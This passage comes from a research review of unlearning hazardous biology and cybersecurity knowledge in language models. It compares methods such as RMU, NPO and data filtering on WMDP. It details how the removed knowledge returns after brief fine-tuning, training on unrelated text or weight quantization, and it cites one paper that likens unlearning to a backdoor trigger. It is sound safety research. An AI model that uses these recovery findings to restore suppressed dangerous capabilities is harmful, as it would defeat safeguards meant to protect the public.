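where h_old and h_new are the representations before and after the change, c sets the strength of the push, and α sets how much the retain set counts. The forget set contained research papers for biology and passages from public code repositories for cybersecurity, but no WMDP questions. The method therefore had to generalise from a sample to a whole body of hazardous knowledge, which is unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' strict sense.

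The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions instead of 4,157 and replaces CUT with RMU. RMU has the same two parts as CUT, but on forget-set text it pushes the representation towards c·u, where u is a fixed random direction. The later layers then receive a signal that has little to do with the text's content.

The table gives the first version's results for CUT on two language models. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

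| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, while the general knowledge score fell by less than four points. None of the three older methods in the comparison came close to these results. RMU gave similar results when Ataee and Triantafillou tested it on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The biology score fell from 69.8% to 32.9%, the cybersecurity score from 44.2% to 25.9%, and the MMLU score only from 66.3% to 64.3%.

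Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the reduction in risk would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

### What a general exam misses

The MMLU average hid damage to knowledge close to the target. After CUT, Zephyr-7B did about as well as before on college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply. Those two exams test introductory knowledge, which Li and colleagues wanted to keep.

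The retain set explains some of this damage. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and cybersecurity texts to protect adjacent knowledge, but CUT worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. They say this was because harmless texts from the same field taught the model what it was supposed to forget. They therefore used Wikipedia articles, which gave CUT almost no information about which virology knowledge to keep.

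Such losses barely change a model's average score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, including 166 on virology, 144 on college biology and 100 on computer security. If a model like Llama-3.1-8B forgot all three subjects and had to guess, it would lose about 180 correct answers, and its average would fall by about 1.3 points.

Li and colleagues expected some loss of this kind, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. They suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This would limit the harm from collateral damage, but it would not make the removal more precise.

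### Measuring damage next to the target

To look for this damage inside the model, Ataee and Triantafillou used TRIAGE, their measure of how far unlearning shifts a model's sensitivity to different texts. The adjacent text was general bioscience and programming, and the generic text came from Wikipedia. If L(x) is the model's prediction error on a text x and θ_i is one parameter, the sensitivity is

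F_i = average over the texts of (∂L(x)/∂θ_i)².

The derivative is the rate at which the error changes as the parameter changes. If F_i is large, a small change to that parameter would noticeably alter the model's predictions on this kind of text. The method then compares all the sensitivities before and after unlearning:

shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ ÷ ‖F_before‖ × 100%.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with sensitivities of 5 and 2. If unlearning changes these to 1 and 2, the shift is 4 ÷ √(5² + 2²), or about 74%. The adjacency gap is the shift on hazardous text minus the shift on adjacent text. A positive gap means unlearning changed the model more for hazardous text than for adjacent text.

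Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the shifts on Llama-3.1-8B for six of the methods. ATU hardly changed the model, so it serves as a baseline. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, NPO stands for negative preference optimisation, and DPO is a related method that trains the model to prefer a substitute answer.

| Method | Hazardous text | Adjacent text | Generic text |
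|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% |

DPO hardly affected generic text, but its effect on adjacent text was more than twice its effect on the target.

Of the 12 methods, only RMU had a positive gap on this model without also damaging generic text, and that gap was about one percentage point. The figure for adjacent text alone had a larger uncertainty, ±1.19 points. The gap also came entirely from cybersecurity, where the shift was 8.12% for hazardous text and 6.06% for adjacent text. In biology the shifts were 5.98% and 6.03%, so RMU altered the model about as much for harmless bioscience as for hazardous virology. A separate set of measurements in the same paper put the biology shifts at 5.66%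 and 4.81%, a small positive gap.

Ataee and Triantafillou sort the results into four classes. A run is a "no-op" if every shift is below 1.5%, and "globally destructive" if generic text shifts by more than 1% and by at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two shifts. The remaining runs are "partially localized" if the adjacency gap is positive and "collateral dominant" if it isn't. Of the 48 combinations of method and model, 12 were no-ops, 13 were globally destructive, 19 were collateral dominant and four were partially localized.

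The result depends on the model as well as the method. RMU was partially localized on both Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B, and a no-op on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. The researchers used one group of settings per method, so some of the failures may reflect poor tuning.

### Do exam scores show the same damage?

A change in sensitivity doesn't prove that the model has lost any knowledge, so Ataee and Triantafillou also compared exam scores. They used the WMDP questions to measure hazardous knowledge and the MMLU exams in virology, college biology and computer security to measure adjacent knowledge. Relative to its original value, RMU cut accuracy by 48.4% on the hazardous questions and 27.9% on the adjacent ones.

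The second figure comes from small samples of at most 40 questions each. On the full adjacent exams, the drop is closer to 19%, with ATU as the baseline. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each full exam.

| Method | WMDP biology | College biology | Virology | WMDP cyber | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU (baseline) | 70% | 77% | 53% | 44% | 82% |
| RMU | 33% | 74% | 49% | 26% | 58% |
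| Adaptive-RMU | 27% | 71% | 31% | 26% | 32% |
| NPO | 53% | 76% | 54% | 28% | 58% |
| DPO | 64% | 75% | 53% | 39% | 70% |
| Gradient ascent | 25% | 28% | 28% | 27% | 28% |

In biology, RMU looks quite selective. It removed more than half of the correct answers to hazardous questions but lowered scores by only four points in virology and three in college biology. This is evidence that hazardous biology can be separated from ordinary biology. Adaptive-RMU brought the hazardous score six points closer to guessing than RMU did, but its virology score was 18 points lower. The two methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that removing the last of the hazardous knowledge may do the most damage to ordinary knowledge.

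RMU did worse on cybersecurity, where it lowered the WMDP score by 18 points and the score in ordinary computer security by 24. The model had less of the hazardous knowledge to lose, since its WMDP score started at only 44%, and some of the questions test skills such as interpreting code, which harmless programming also requires.

RMU was more selective in cybersecurity than in biology by the sensitivity measure, but more selective in biology by exam results. The two measures use different material, and a computer security exam is closer to the targeted knowledge than general programming text is.

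Sensitivity and exam scores also diverge for other methods. Across all 12, the adjacency gap in sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in exam scores (−0.13). DPO had the largest shift on adjacent text but lowered adjacent accuracy by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the exams may miss damage that other questions would reveal, or that the parameters may have changed in ways that don't affect what the model can do. They recommend using the sensitivity gap as a sign that a model needs further testing, and don't claim that it predicts lost knowledge.

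NPO multiplied Qwen3-32B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on hazardous documents by about 10⁴⁰, but the model still answered 83% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, slightly more than before. Since the forget set consists of documents, NPO may have taught the model to fail on text that looks like those documents without affecting its ability to answer exam questions.

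### Were the Harry Potter books easier to remove?

Ataee and Triantafillou got a different result when the target was the text of Harry Potter books. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO shifted sensitivity by 13.29% on the forget set and only 0.03% on adjacent text. When NPO targeted hazardous knowledge in the same model, it affected adjacent text twice as much as the target.

This may be evidence that a self-contained subject is easier to remove, though the two tests differ in other ways that could also explain the result. A fictional world has a clear boundary, and little else in a model's training depends on it, whereas hazardous virology uses the same concepts as the rest of biology.

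Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the contrast to how they chose the adjacent text. They describe it in one place as another part of the same fictional world and in another as different books, so it isn't clear how much knowledge it shares with the target. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, it was closer to its forget set than the adjacent text in any of their other tests was. But when they listed the 10,000 parameters to which each kind of text was most sensitive, the adjacent text shared 54% of its list with the forgotten books and 75% with ordinary Wikipedia articles. NPO may have spared the adjacent text because the model processed it much like any other English text.

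The model had also learned the books recently, during fine-tuning before the test, whereas it had learned biology in its original training, but this difference probably isn't enough to explain the result. In the same kind of test on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, which the model had also just learned, gradient ascent shifted sensitivity by 11.64% on the authors the model was supposed to forget and by 11.50% on the others. The authors' biographies are all alike, so the target was narrow but closely resembled the material the model was supposed to keep.

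The figure for the books also rests on little text, since the forget set contained only four documents and the sensitivity measurements covered just part of the first. A model retrained without the books would predict them less well, but NPO and two related methods did far more damage, multiplying perplexity on them by at least 10²⁶. The removal was therefore well confined, but it did not closely reproduce the behavior of a model that had never been trained on the books. Another reason for caution is that every method in Xu and colleagues' test on the same fictional world badly damaged the material it should have kept.

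In a fairer comparison, a model would learn a self-contained subject and an interwoven one in the same way, and the adjacent texts would be equally close to each target. The current contrast fits the idea that self-contained subjects are easier to remove, but until someone runs the fairer comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the subject.

### What happened after further training

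Ataee and Triantafillou then briefly trained 11 of the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models on a small sample of the forget set. The original model had answered 57% of the hazardous questions correctly, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The results fell into three groups.

Three methods had hardly changed the model, so there was no lost knowledge to recover. Five others (RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, DPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO) had changed it without ruining its general abilities. RMU had lowered accuracy to 29%, and the further training raised it back to 57%. With the other four, accuracy also returned to between 56% and 58%. The researchers did not give the same training to a model that had never learned the material. Still, a model is unlikely to learn the answers to thousands of varied questions from a few dozen documents, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the parameters.

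Harmless knowledge came back at the same time. On the small samples, RMU had lowered accuracy in computer security from 75% to 50%, and the further training restored it to 75%, although the training text came from the forget set. This fits Sondej and Yang's suspicion that collateral damage and shallow removal have the same cause. RMU may have blocked the model's access to a whole area of knowledge, both hazardous and harmless, and the further training may have restored that access.

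The last group consists of three methods, including gradient ascent, whose models regained at most 1.2 percentage points with further training. Judged on durability alone, these methods would have been the best in the study, but they left the models unable to answer ordinary questions too. Even this resistance isn't dependable. On Zephyr-7B, further training after gradient ascent raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 16.5 points and on general questions from 26% to 55%.

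Among the eight models that still worked, those with a larger sensitivity shift on hazardous text recovered more, with a correlation of 0.76. But the five that had lost any knowledge recovered nearly all of it. The correlation may therefore mean only that methods with larger shifts had usually removed more knowledge.

### When a prompt mixes both kinds of knowledge

Benchmarks normally test hazardous and harmless knowledge in separate questions, but people often ask about both at once. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox's active ingredient is a toxin that a developer may have trained the model to forget. It isn't obvious how the model should answer if the unlearning worked well.

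Their benchmark tests simpler mixtures, such as a question from the forget set joined to an unrelated question from the retain set. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, for instance, the prompt might ask what Harry sees in a magic mirror and then ask about a kingdom in a different series of novels. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the original model's answer to the second question appears in the unlearned model's answer.

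After gradient ascent on the Harry Potter material, the score was 0.31 when the harmless question was asked alone and 0.14 when it followed a forbidden one. The scores were 0.23 and 0.06 for WMDP, and 0.25 and 0.09 for facts about famous people. Scores dropped similarly after NPO.

These drops probably overstate the damage, because some of the fall may come from asking two questions at once. Hu and colleagues do not report how the original model's answers to the double questions would score. In the example they print, the original model answered the harmless half, a request to state a mathematical theorem, in different words than when that question came alone. They also acknowledge that their measures of answer quality are far from perfect.

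Another of their tests is better controlled. It replaces one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set. For example, one of the four numerical options in an algebra question might become the name of a viral protein. The correct answer stays the same, and the question arguably becomes easier. Yet the replacement lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 49.7% in the model trained with RMU, and changed it by less than a point in those trained with gradient ascent or NPO.

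The model hadn't forgotten algebra, since it could answer the same questions without the extra term. RMU probably makes a model disrupt its own processing at any sign of the hazardous topic, as Farrell and colleagues' reading of earlier work also suggests. No subject exam would reveal the resulting gaps, because they depend on which words appear in the prompt. A model retrained without hazardous virology might not recognise the protein's name, but that shouldn't affect its algebra.

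Hu and colleagues also tested whether forgotten answers return after training on harmless text that doesn't contain them. For WMDP after gradient ascent, overlap with the original answers rose from 0.12 to 0.31 with text loosely related to the forget set, 0.17 with text on a broader neighbouring subject and 0.15 with meaningless Latin filler. The filler can't have taught the model any biology. The gain from it may not reflect recovered knowledge either, because gradient ascent had left the model writing very poorly, and more fluent text would match the original answers better even if it got the facts wrong. The larger gain from related text is harder to explain this way.

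### How narrow a target is WMDP?

All of these results are about removing a category of knowledge. The biology part of WMDP covers several areas of research, and a method that does well on it has made the model worse at questions across all of them. Together, those areas are narrower than biology but much broader than a single dangerous capability.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that removal generalises within this category. While writing the benchmark, they set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Both of their models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, before and after CUT. The forget set contained neither group of questions, so the method had suppressed an area of knowledge broad enough to include both. This breadth is useful to a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of the whole area, but it also helps explain the damage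 to introductory virology.

The category also includes knowledge with important benign uses. In the first version of WMDP, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions were about research on viral vectors, modified viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Li and colleagues included this area because they judged that easy public access to it would bring little benefit and could do harm. A method therefore gets a better WMDP score for deleting all knowledge of viral vectors, including what a gene therapist needs. To test whether a method removes only the dangerous capability, a benchmark would have to penalise that loss, using paired questions about harmful and beneficial uses of the same knowledge, as Kale and Harris did for their 68 concepts.

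## How easily does removed knowledge come back?

A model that does badly on questions about removed knowledge may have lost that knowledge, or may still have it but no longer use it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of removal. At the first, behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answers to ordinary questions, but the knowledge may still be in its parameters. At the second, the knowledge is weaker but still present. At the third, it is gone, and even someone with full access to the parameters cannot recover it. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the first level and calls the third an open challenge.

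Further training can help show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, but only if it doesn't reteach the facts being tested. One way to ensure this is to remove many facts that are unrelated to each other, train the model on some of them, and test it on the others. For example, knowing the year of one historical event is almost no help in guessing the year of another, so if training on some years restores the others, those others were still in the model.

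### Testing facts that nobody retaught

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this principle. They illustrate their definition of removal with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the original training would have produced slightly different parameters. Unlearning has removed the date if the parameters it leaves behind give no clue to which year was right:

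I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original model's parameters, U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the researchers estimated it. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions without the ones that tested skills or overlapped with others. After unlearning each kind, they trained the model on four-fifths of the removed material and tested it on the rest. In the MMLU test, the held-out fifth was a whole group of subjects. Their score was

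recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them,

with both models measured after the same further training.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. This counts only runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained questions. The rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the model had regained 81% of what it knew beyond guessing.

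A control with invented birthdays supports the reasoning. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on one-fifth of them after training on the rest, so knowing some of the birthdays is little help in guessing the others. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on all the birthdays and then used unlearning to remove them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to guessing. This adds to the evidence that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove, so experiments on invented people may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

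When Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, further training still restored most of the removed years. The need to protect other knowledge was therefore not the only thing limiting the method.

The test can show that knowledge survived but can't prove that it is gone, because if a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not expose the others. The test also needs facts that are independent, so that learning one doesn't help with learning another. Deeb and Roger point out that a capability such as coding is hard to divide this way. Any coding exercise teaches something useful for the next. Developers therefore can't use the cleanest test of removal on the kind of target they worry about most.

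### How little the new text needs to contain

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that a model can relearn a removed name from text that never mentions it. They made a small model forget ten of the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, then trained it on removed material about the same authors that left out one book by each. In a second experiment, they removed a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, then trained it on passages that didn't include the name Hermione Granger. In both experiments, the model produced the missing names more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made the names harder to recover. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning, but "Hermione Granger" again after the further training.

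*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text related to a removed subject loses most of its advantage in restoring that knowledge when models receive equal training and each is judged at its best point. In the earlier BLUR benchmark, text closer to the removed subject restored more of it, which seemed to confirm that text on a topic revives other knowledge of that topic. But the collections of text differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. In the fairer comparison, even meaningless Latin filler restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about the books.

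Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than their topic. They tested this on TOFU, where the model had to forget the full names of certain authors. One set of training questions asked other things about those authors. A second set asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The researchers measured similarity of form as

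1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text).

Similarity to the forgotten questions averaged 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. Training on the second set restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, the first set restored no names, while the second restored them after a little training.

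This result is surprising because the first set can contain names the model was supposed to have forgotten. One of its questions asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set contains nothing about him, but it trains the model on questions that ask for an author's full name. Unlearning had apparently disrupted how the model answered that type of question more than its knowledge of the names. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so form may matter less for ordinary text.

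SCRUB, the method that suppressed the names soonest, was also the most vulnerable, and the second set could restore everything SCRUB had suppressed. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes, more generally, that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal and that recovery tests can change which method looks best.

### Recovery in one field after training on another

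In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a model together, then briefly trained it on text from only one of the two fields. Like CUT, their method adds a fixed direction to the model's representation of forget-set text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the version of the method that uses a random direction.

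| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 43.3 | 58.4 |
| After unlearning both fields | 26.8 | 25.3 | 55.9 |
| After further training on biology | 59.0 | 33.6 | 57.5 |
| After further training on cybersecurity | 58.1 | 42.3 | 58.2 |

Training on cybersecurity text restored the biology score almost as well as training on biology text did. Cybersecurity text can't have taught the model biology, so nearly all of its biology knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Training on biology text restored only a little under half of the lost cybersecurity score.

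Deeb and Roger's MMLU test supports the same conclusion. Yoon and colleagues cite it as a case in which training on chemistry brought back business knowledge, but Deeb and Roger had applied unlearning to the training subjects as well as the held-out ones. Neither experiment shows that text from any given field will restore knowledge of every other field.

Some of Dang and colleagues' other versions resisted recovery better. These versions replaced the random direction with one that tracks a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. After the same training on cybersecurity, their biology scores rose to between 28% and 34%. More extensive tests in the same paper found full recovery from small amounts of related text, so these versions may only have delayed it.

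### Recovery without any training

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter less precisely. Four bits per parameter allow only 16 values, so compression rounds each parameter to the nearest one. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0 and 1, and unlearning has changed a parameter from 0.30 to 0.32. Both numbers round to 0, so compression erases the change.

Sadhu and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods typically made changes to parameters that were 47 to 828 times smaller than the smallest gap between the values that parameters can be rounded to. If the parameters are spread evenly across the gaps, a change 47 times smaller than the gap will alter the rounded value of only about one parameter in 47.

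Compressing Llama-3.1-8B by rounding its weights partly reversed the effect of gradient-based methods that had achieved meaningful forgetting of hazardous biology, raising accuracy by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Earlier work that Sadhu and colleagues cite reported recovery of up to 83%. The methods whose effects survived compression had mostly removed little to begin with, lowering accuracy on the forget set by an average of 1.6 points. Rounding adds no information about biology, so there is no need to check whether the model relearned the answers.

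A calculation in the same paper connects the problem to entanglement. Suppose unlearning changes N parameters by equal amounts and may raise the error on retained text by at most ε. Let F be the average sensitivity of retained text to those parameters, the same kind of quantity that TRIAGE measures. Each parameter can then change by at most about

√(2ε ÷ (N × F)).

For a model with 8 billion parameters, ε = 0.02 and F close to 1, the limit is 0.0000022. The smallest gap between rounded values is about 0.00084, roughly 380 times the limit. F increases when the retained knowledge depends more on the same parameters, which makes the permitted changes smaller and more fragile. The estimate assumes that unlearning spreads its changes over the whole model, as most methods do.

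### Why does the knowledge return?

Sondej and Yang attribute the return of removed knowledge to entanglement. In their account, strong unlearning breaks representations that harmless text also uses, and ordinary training restores the removed knowledge when it repairs them.

A rival explanation is that unlearning suppresses knowledge but leaves it intact. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In this case, words from the forget set become triggers that make the model fail to answer. Further training could then bring the knowledge back just by removing the trigger.

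The model might also rebuild missing facts from what remains. For example, it could work out who Camila Flores's child is from facts about the rest of her family. This could account for some recovery when the facts overlap, but it can't explain why random-seeming years return after training on other years, or why rounding restores knowledge of biology.

Shared damage and thin suppression are harder to tell apart, since both predict that harmless knowledge will return along with the target. Ataee and Triantafillou saw this in computer security, and general knowledge also recovered in the cross-field experiment. But thin suppression should leave most of the model's internal representations as they were, while shared damage should change them until training repairs it.

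Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for these changes in Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. After a single round of unlearning by gradient ascent, the main directions of its internal activity were almost unchanged in every layer, which supports thin suppression. The researchers note that a small change near the output can greatly alter a model's answers without disturbing its deeper representations, much as changing a single bias can stop an image classifier from predicting a class.

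They then made the model unlearn 100 forget sets one after another, at three strengths, and trained it again on all the forgotten text. "Shift" is the average distance the representations of forget-set text moved from their original positions. Each pair of numbers gives the results before and after the further training.

| Strength of unlearning | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Shift |
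|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 0 |
| Low | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| Medium | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| High | 0% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

At low and medium strength, the model became nearly useless, then recovered almost completely. Training on the forget set could have retaught its contents, but it is unlikely to have also retaught everything in the retain set. The representations also moved away from their original state and then most of the way back, as the repair explanation predicts. At high strength, the damage was too great to repair, and the model lost everything else too.

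Both explanations therefore seem to hold, depending on how strong the unlearning is. Gentle unlearning hides the knowledge, while stronger unlearning breaks parts of the model that the target knowledge shares with everything else. The shift varied a lot between runs, especially at high strength, but the gap between the repairable and unrepairable cases was large.

Under the repair explanation, further training on Wikipedia articles should restore removed knowledge by repairing anything that ordinary text uses. It did not restore the hazardous knowledge in Dang and colleagues' cross-field experiment, probably because there was little left for it to repair. The retain set came from the same collection of articles, so the unlearning method had already trained the model to process such text as before.

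### Attempts at more durable removal

If breaking shared parts makes forgetting reversible, a developer should avoid breaking them. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, do this one parameter at a time. Let g_u be the change that would help the model forget and g_r the change that would help it with retained text. The method applies

g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

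If forgetting requires a higher value for a parameter and the retained text requires a lower one, the parameter stays as it is.

MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model on the forget set during unlearning and uses the copy to calculate what to change in the original. The researchers suspect that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant circuits dormant, and that the training signal then no longer reaches them. The circuits are active again in the copy. A third component keeps the unlearning steps from shrinking over time.

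The researchers had run hundreds of small experiments with other approaches. Almost all made the model forget, but relearning typically reversed this immediately. MUDMAN did 40% better than an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that also accounts for further training. Most of the improvement came from the rule about signs. The tests covered three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about large ones.

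The targets were also broad. In one test, the researchers removed the ability to write Python code while protecting the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. In another, the forget set was general molecular biology. They allowed general exam scores to fall by at most one percentage point, but excluded all biology and health questions from those scores, so the limit did not protect related knowledge.

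The rule on signs would probably allow far fewer parameters to change when the target is narrow. The edits for the capitals of France and Spain have a similarity of 84%, so forgetting one while practising the other pushes most parameters in opposite directions. If the sizes of the changes follow bell curves, only about 18% of parameters would satisfy the rule, compared with half for two unrelated facts. Sondej and Yang's later method deals with this problem more directly by filtering out shared directions instead of individual parameters.

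Durable forgetting may also be suppression that is harder to reverse. MUDMAN worked best when it changed the layers that can switch neurons off. Further training can't update the connections of a neuron that stays off, which would prevent relearning even if those connections still held the knowledge. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that Deeb and Roger's test could help settle whether MUDMAN removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover.

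Sadhu and colleagues' 2026 method, MANSU, is designed to keep removed knowledge from returning when a model is compressed. It edits only the circuit thought to be responsible for that knowledge, then enlarges any change so small that compression would round it away. Compression then lowered accuracy on hazardous biology by a further 4 points instead of raising it, and general exam scores stayed within 3 points of the original model's. The guarantee covers only rounding, so the forgetting might not survive further training.

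Xu and colleagues found one case where the removal seemed irreversible, using a method that updates only the most influential parameters. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and further training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set had also fallen by 14 points, and training on unrelated text is a weak test. In the paper's main experiments, which used other methods, training on a tenth of the forget set restored performance.

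Yoon and colleagues suggest changing the forget set instead. Rewriting its questions in many forms before unlearning made the knowledge less likely to return and reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. This fits their finding that unlearning on questions that all take the same form mostly disrupts one way of answering.

### Do narrow targets come back faster?

None of these experiments varies only the size of the target, so they can't show whether narrow targets return faster than broad ones. Deeb and Roger's experiment comes closest, because it used the same model, methods and number of questions for scattered dates, groups of exam subjects and hazardous knowledge. All three kinds of knowledge came back almost completely. Removing whole subjects evidently didn't make the removal last, but the three kinds differ in more than size. Because nearly everything returned, the recovery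 rate also can't show which kind needed the least training to return.

In the same paper, researchers studied very narrow suppression. They taught a model invented birthdays using only the lower half of its layers, then used only the upper half to suppress some people's birthdays while keeping others'. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the rest. Training on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the other suppressed birthdays back to 83%. The lower layers had kept the facts by design, so this shows that the retraining test can detect narrow suppression, but not that narrow targets are more fragile.

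In a remark about earlier work, *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) describes recovery as particularly pronounced when the target is a person or other entity, because facts about an entity are closely connected. Most of those connections would also exist inside a broader target.

Either narrow or broad removal could turn out to be easier to reverse. After a narrow removal, the model still has a lot of knowledge of the same form as the target, and Yoon and colleagues showed that training on such knowledge can restore the target. For example, a developer who has removed facts about some people might accidentally restore them by fine-tuning the model on ordinary facts about others. Removing a whole category leaves less of this similar knowledge. But one shared change may suppress the entire category, and the cross-field experiment shows how much can return when a little training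 undoes that change.

A fair comparison would remove the same number of facts from the same text, either scattered or grouped by person or subject, then measure recovery against a model that never learned them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri's invented biographies already provide both kinds of target. But the models in that study learned the facts through fine-tuning, and the birthday experiment suggests that such knowledge may not return the same way as knowledge from the original training.

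## Does leaving the knowledge out of training avoid the problem?

Quick relearning is a problem only if the model has already learned the unwanted material. Data filtering keeps that material out of the training data. A perfect filter would produce the retraining reference itself, a model trained without the material. But the developer then has to find the material among hundreds of millions of documents before training starts, instead of finding the knowledge among billions of parameters afterward.

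### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving hazardous biology out of training. They built a keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. They then used a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled documents, to sort the rest by meaning. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

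The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). For the main stage of training, they removed every document the keyword list had flagged, 8.42% of the total, from the filtered models' data. For a shorter final stage, they removed all flagged documents (9.36%) from one filtered model's data and only those the classifier also labeled hazardous (4.96%) from another's.

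Outside biology, the filtered models did about as well on exams as the unfiltered one. Measuring what they knew about hazardous biology was harder, because a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. On ordinary multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with the unlearning method Circuit Breakers.

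The filter was also wasteful. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college exams to check whether filtering had damaged the model's general knowledge of biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP, so their results are weak evidence about the harmless knowledge closest to the target.

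Filtering's clearest advantage was durability. Earlier protections usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training on the removed subject, while the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, as we would expect if filtering had kept that knowledge out.

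O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much training in absolute terms. They suspect the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge would be the shortage of good training text, since the WMDP materials alone cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, though further training defeated the combination. A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it still has the reading and reasoning skills it learned from the rest of its training data. If a dangerous capability consists largely of such skills, filtering out the facts removes only part of it.

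### Filtering single words

Deleting a whole document is wasteful when only a sentence or two is unwanted. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens when they tried to produce a model with knowledge of biology but not medicine. One document they labelled is about growing vegetables indoors and mentions food poisoning in passing. A document filter has to keep or delete all of it, while a token filter can hide just that mention.

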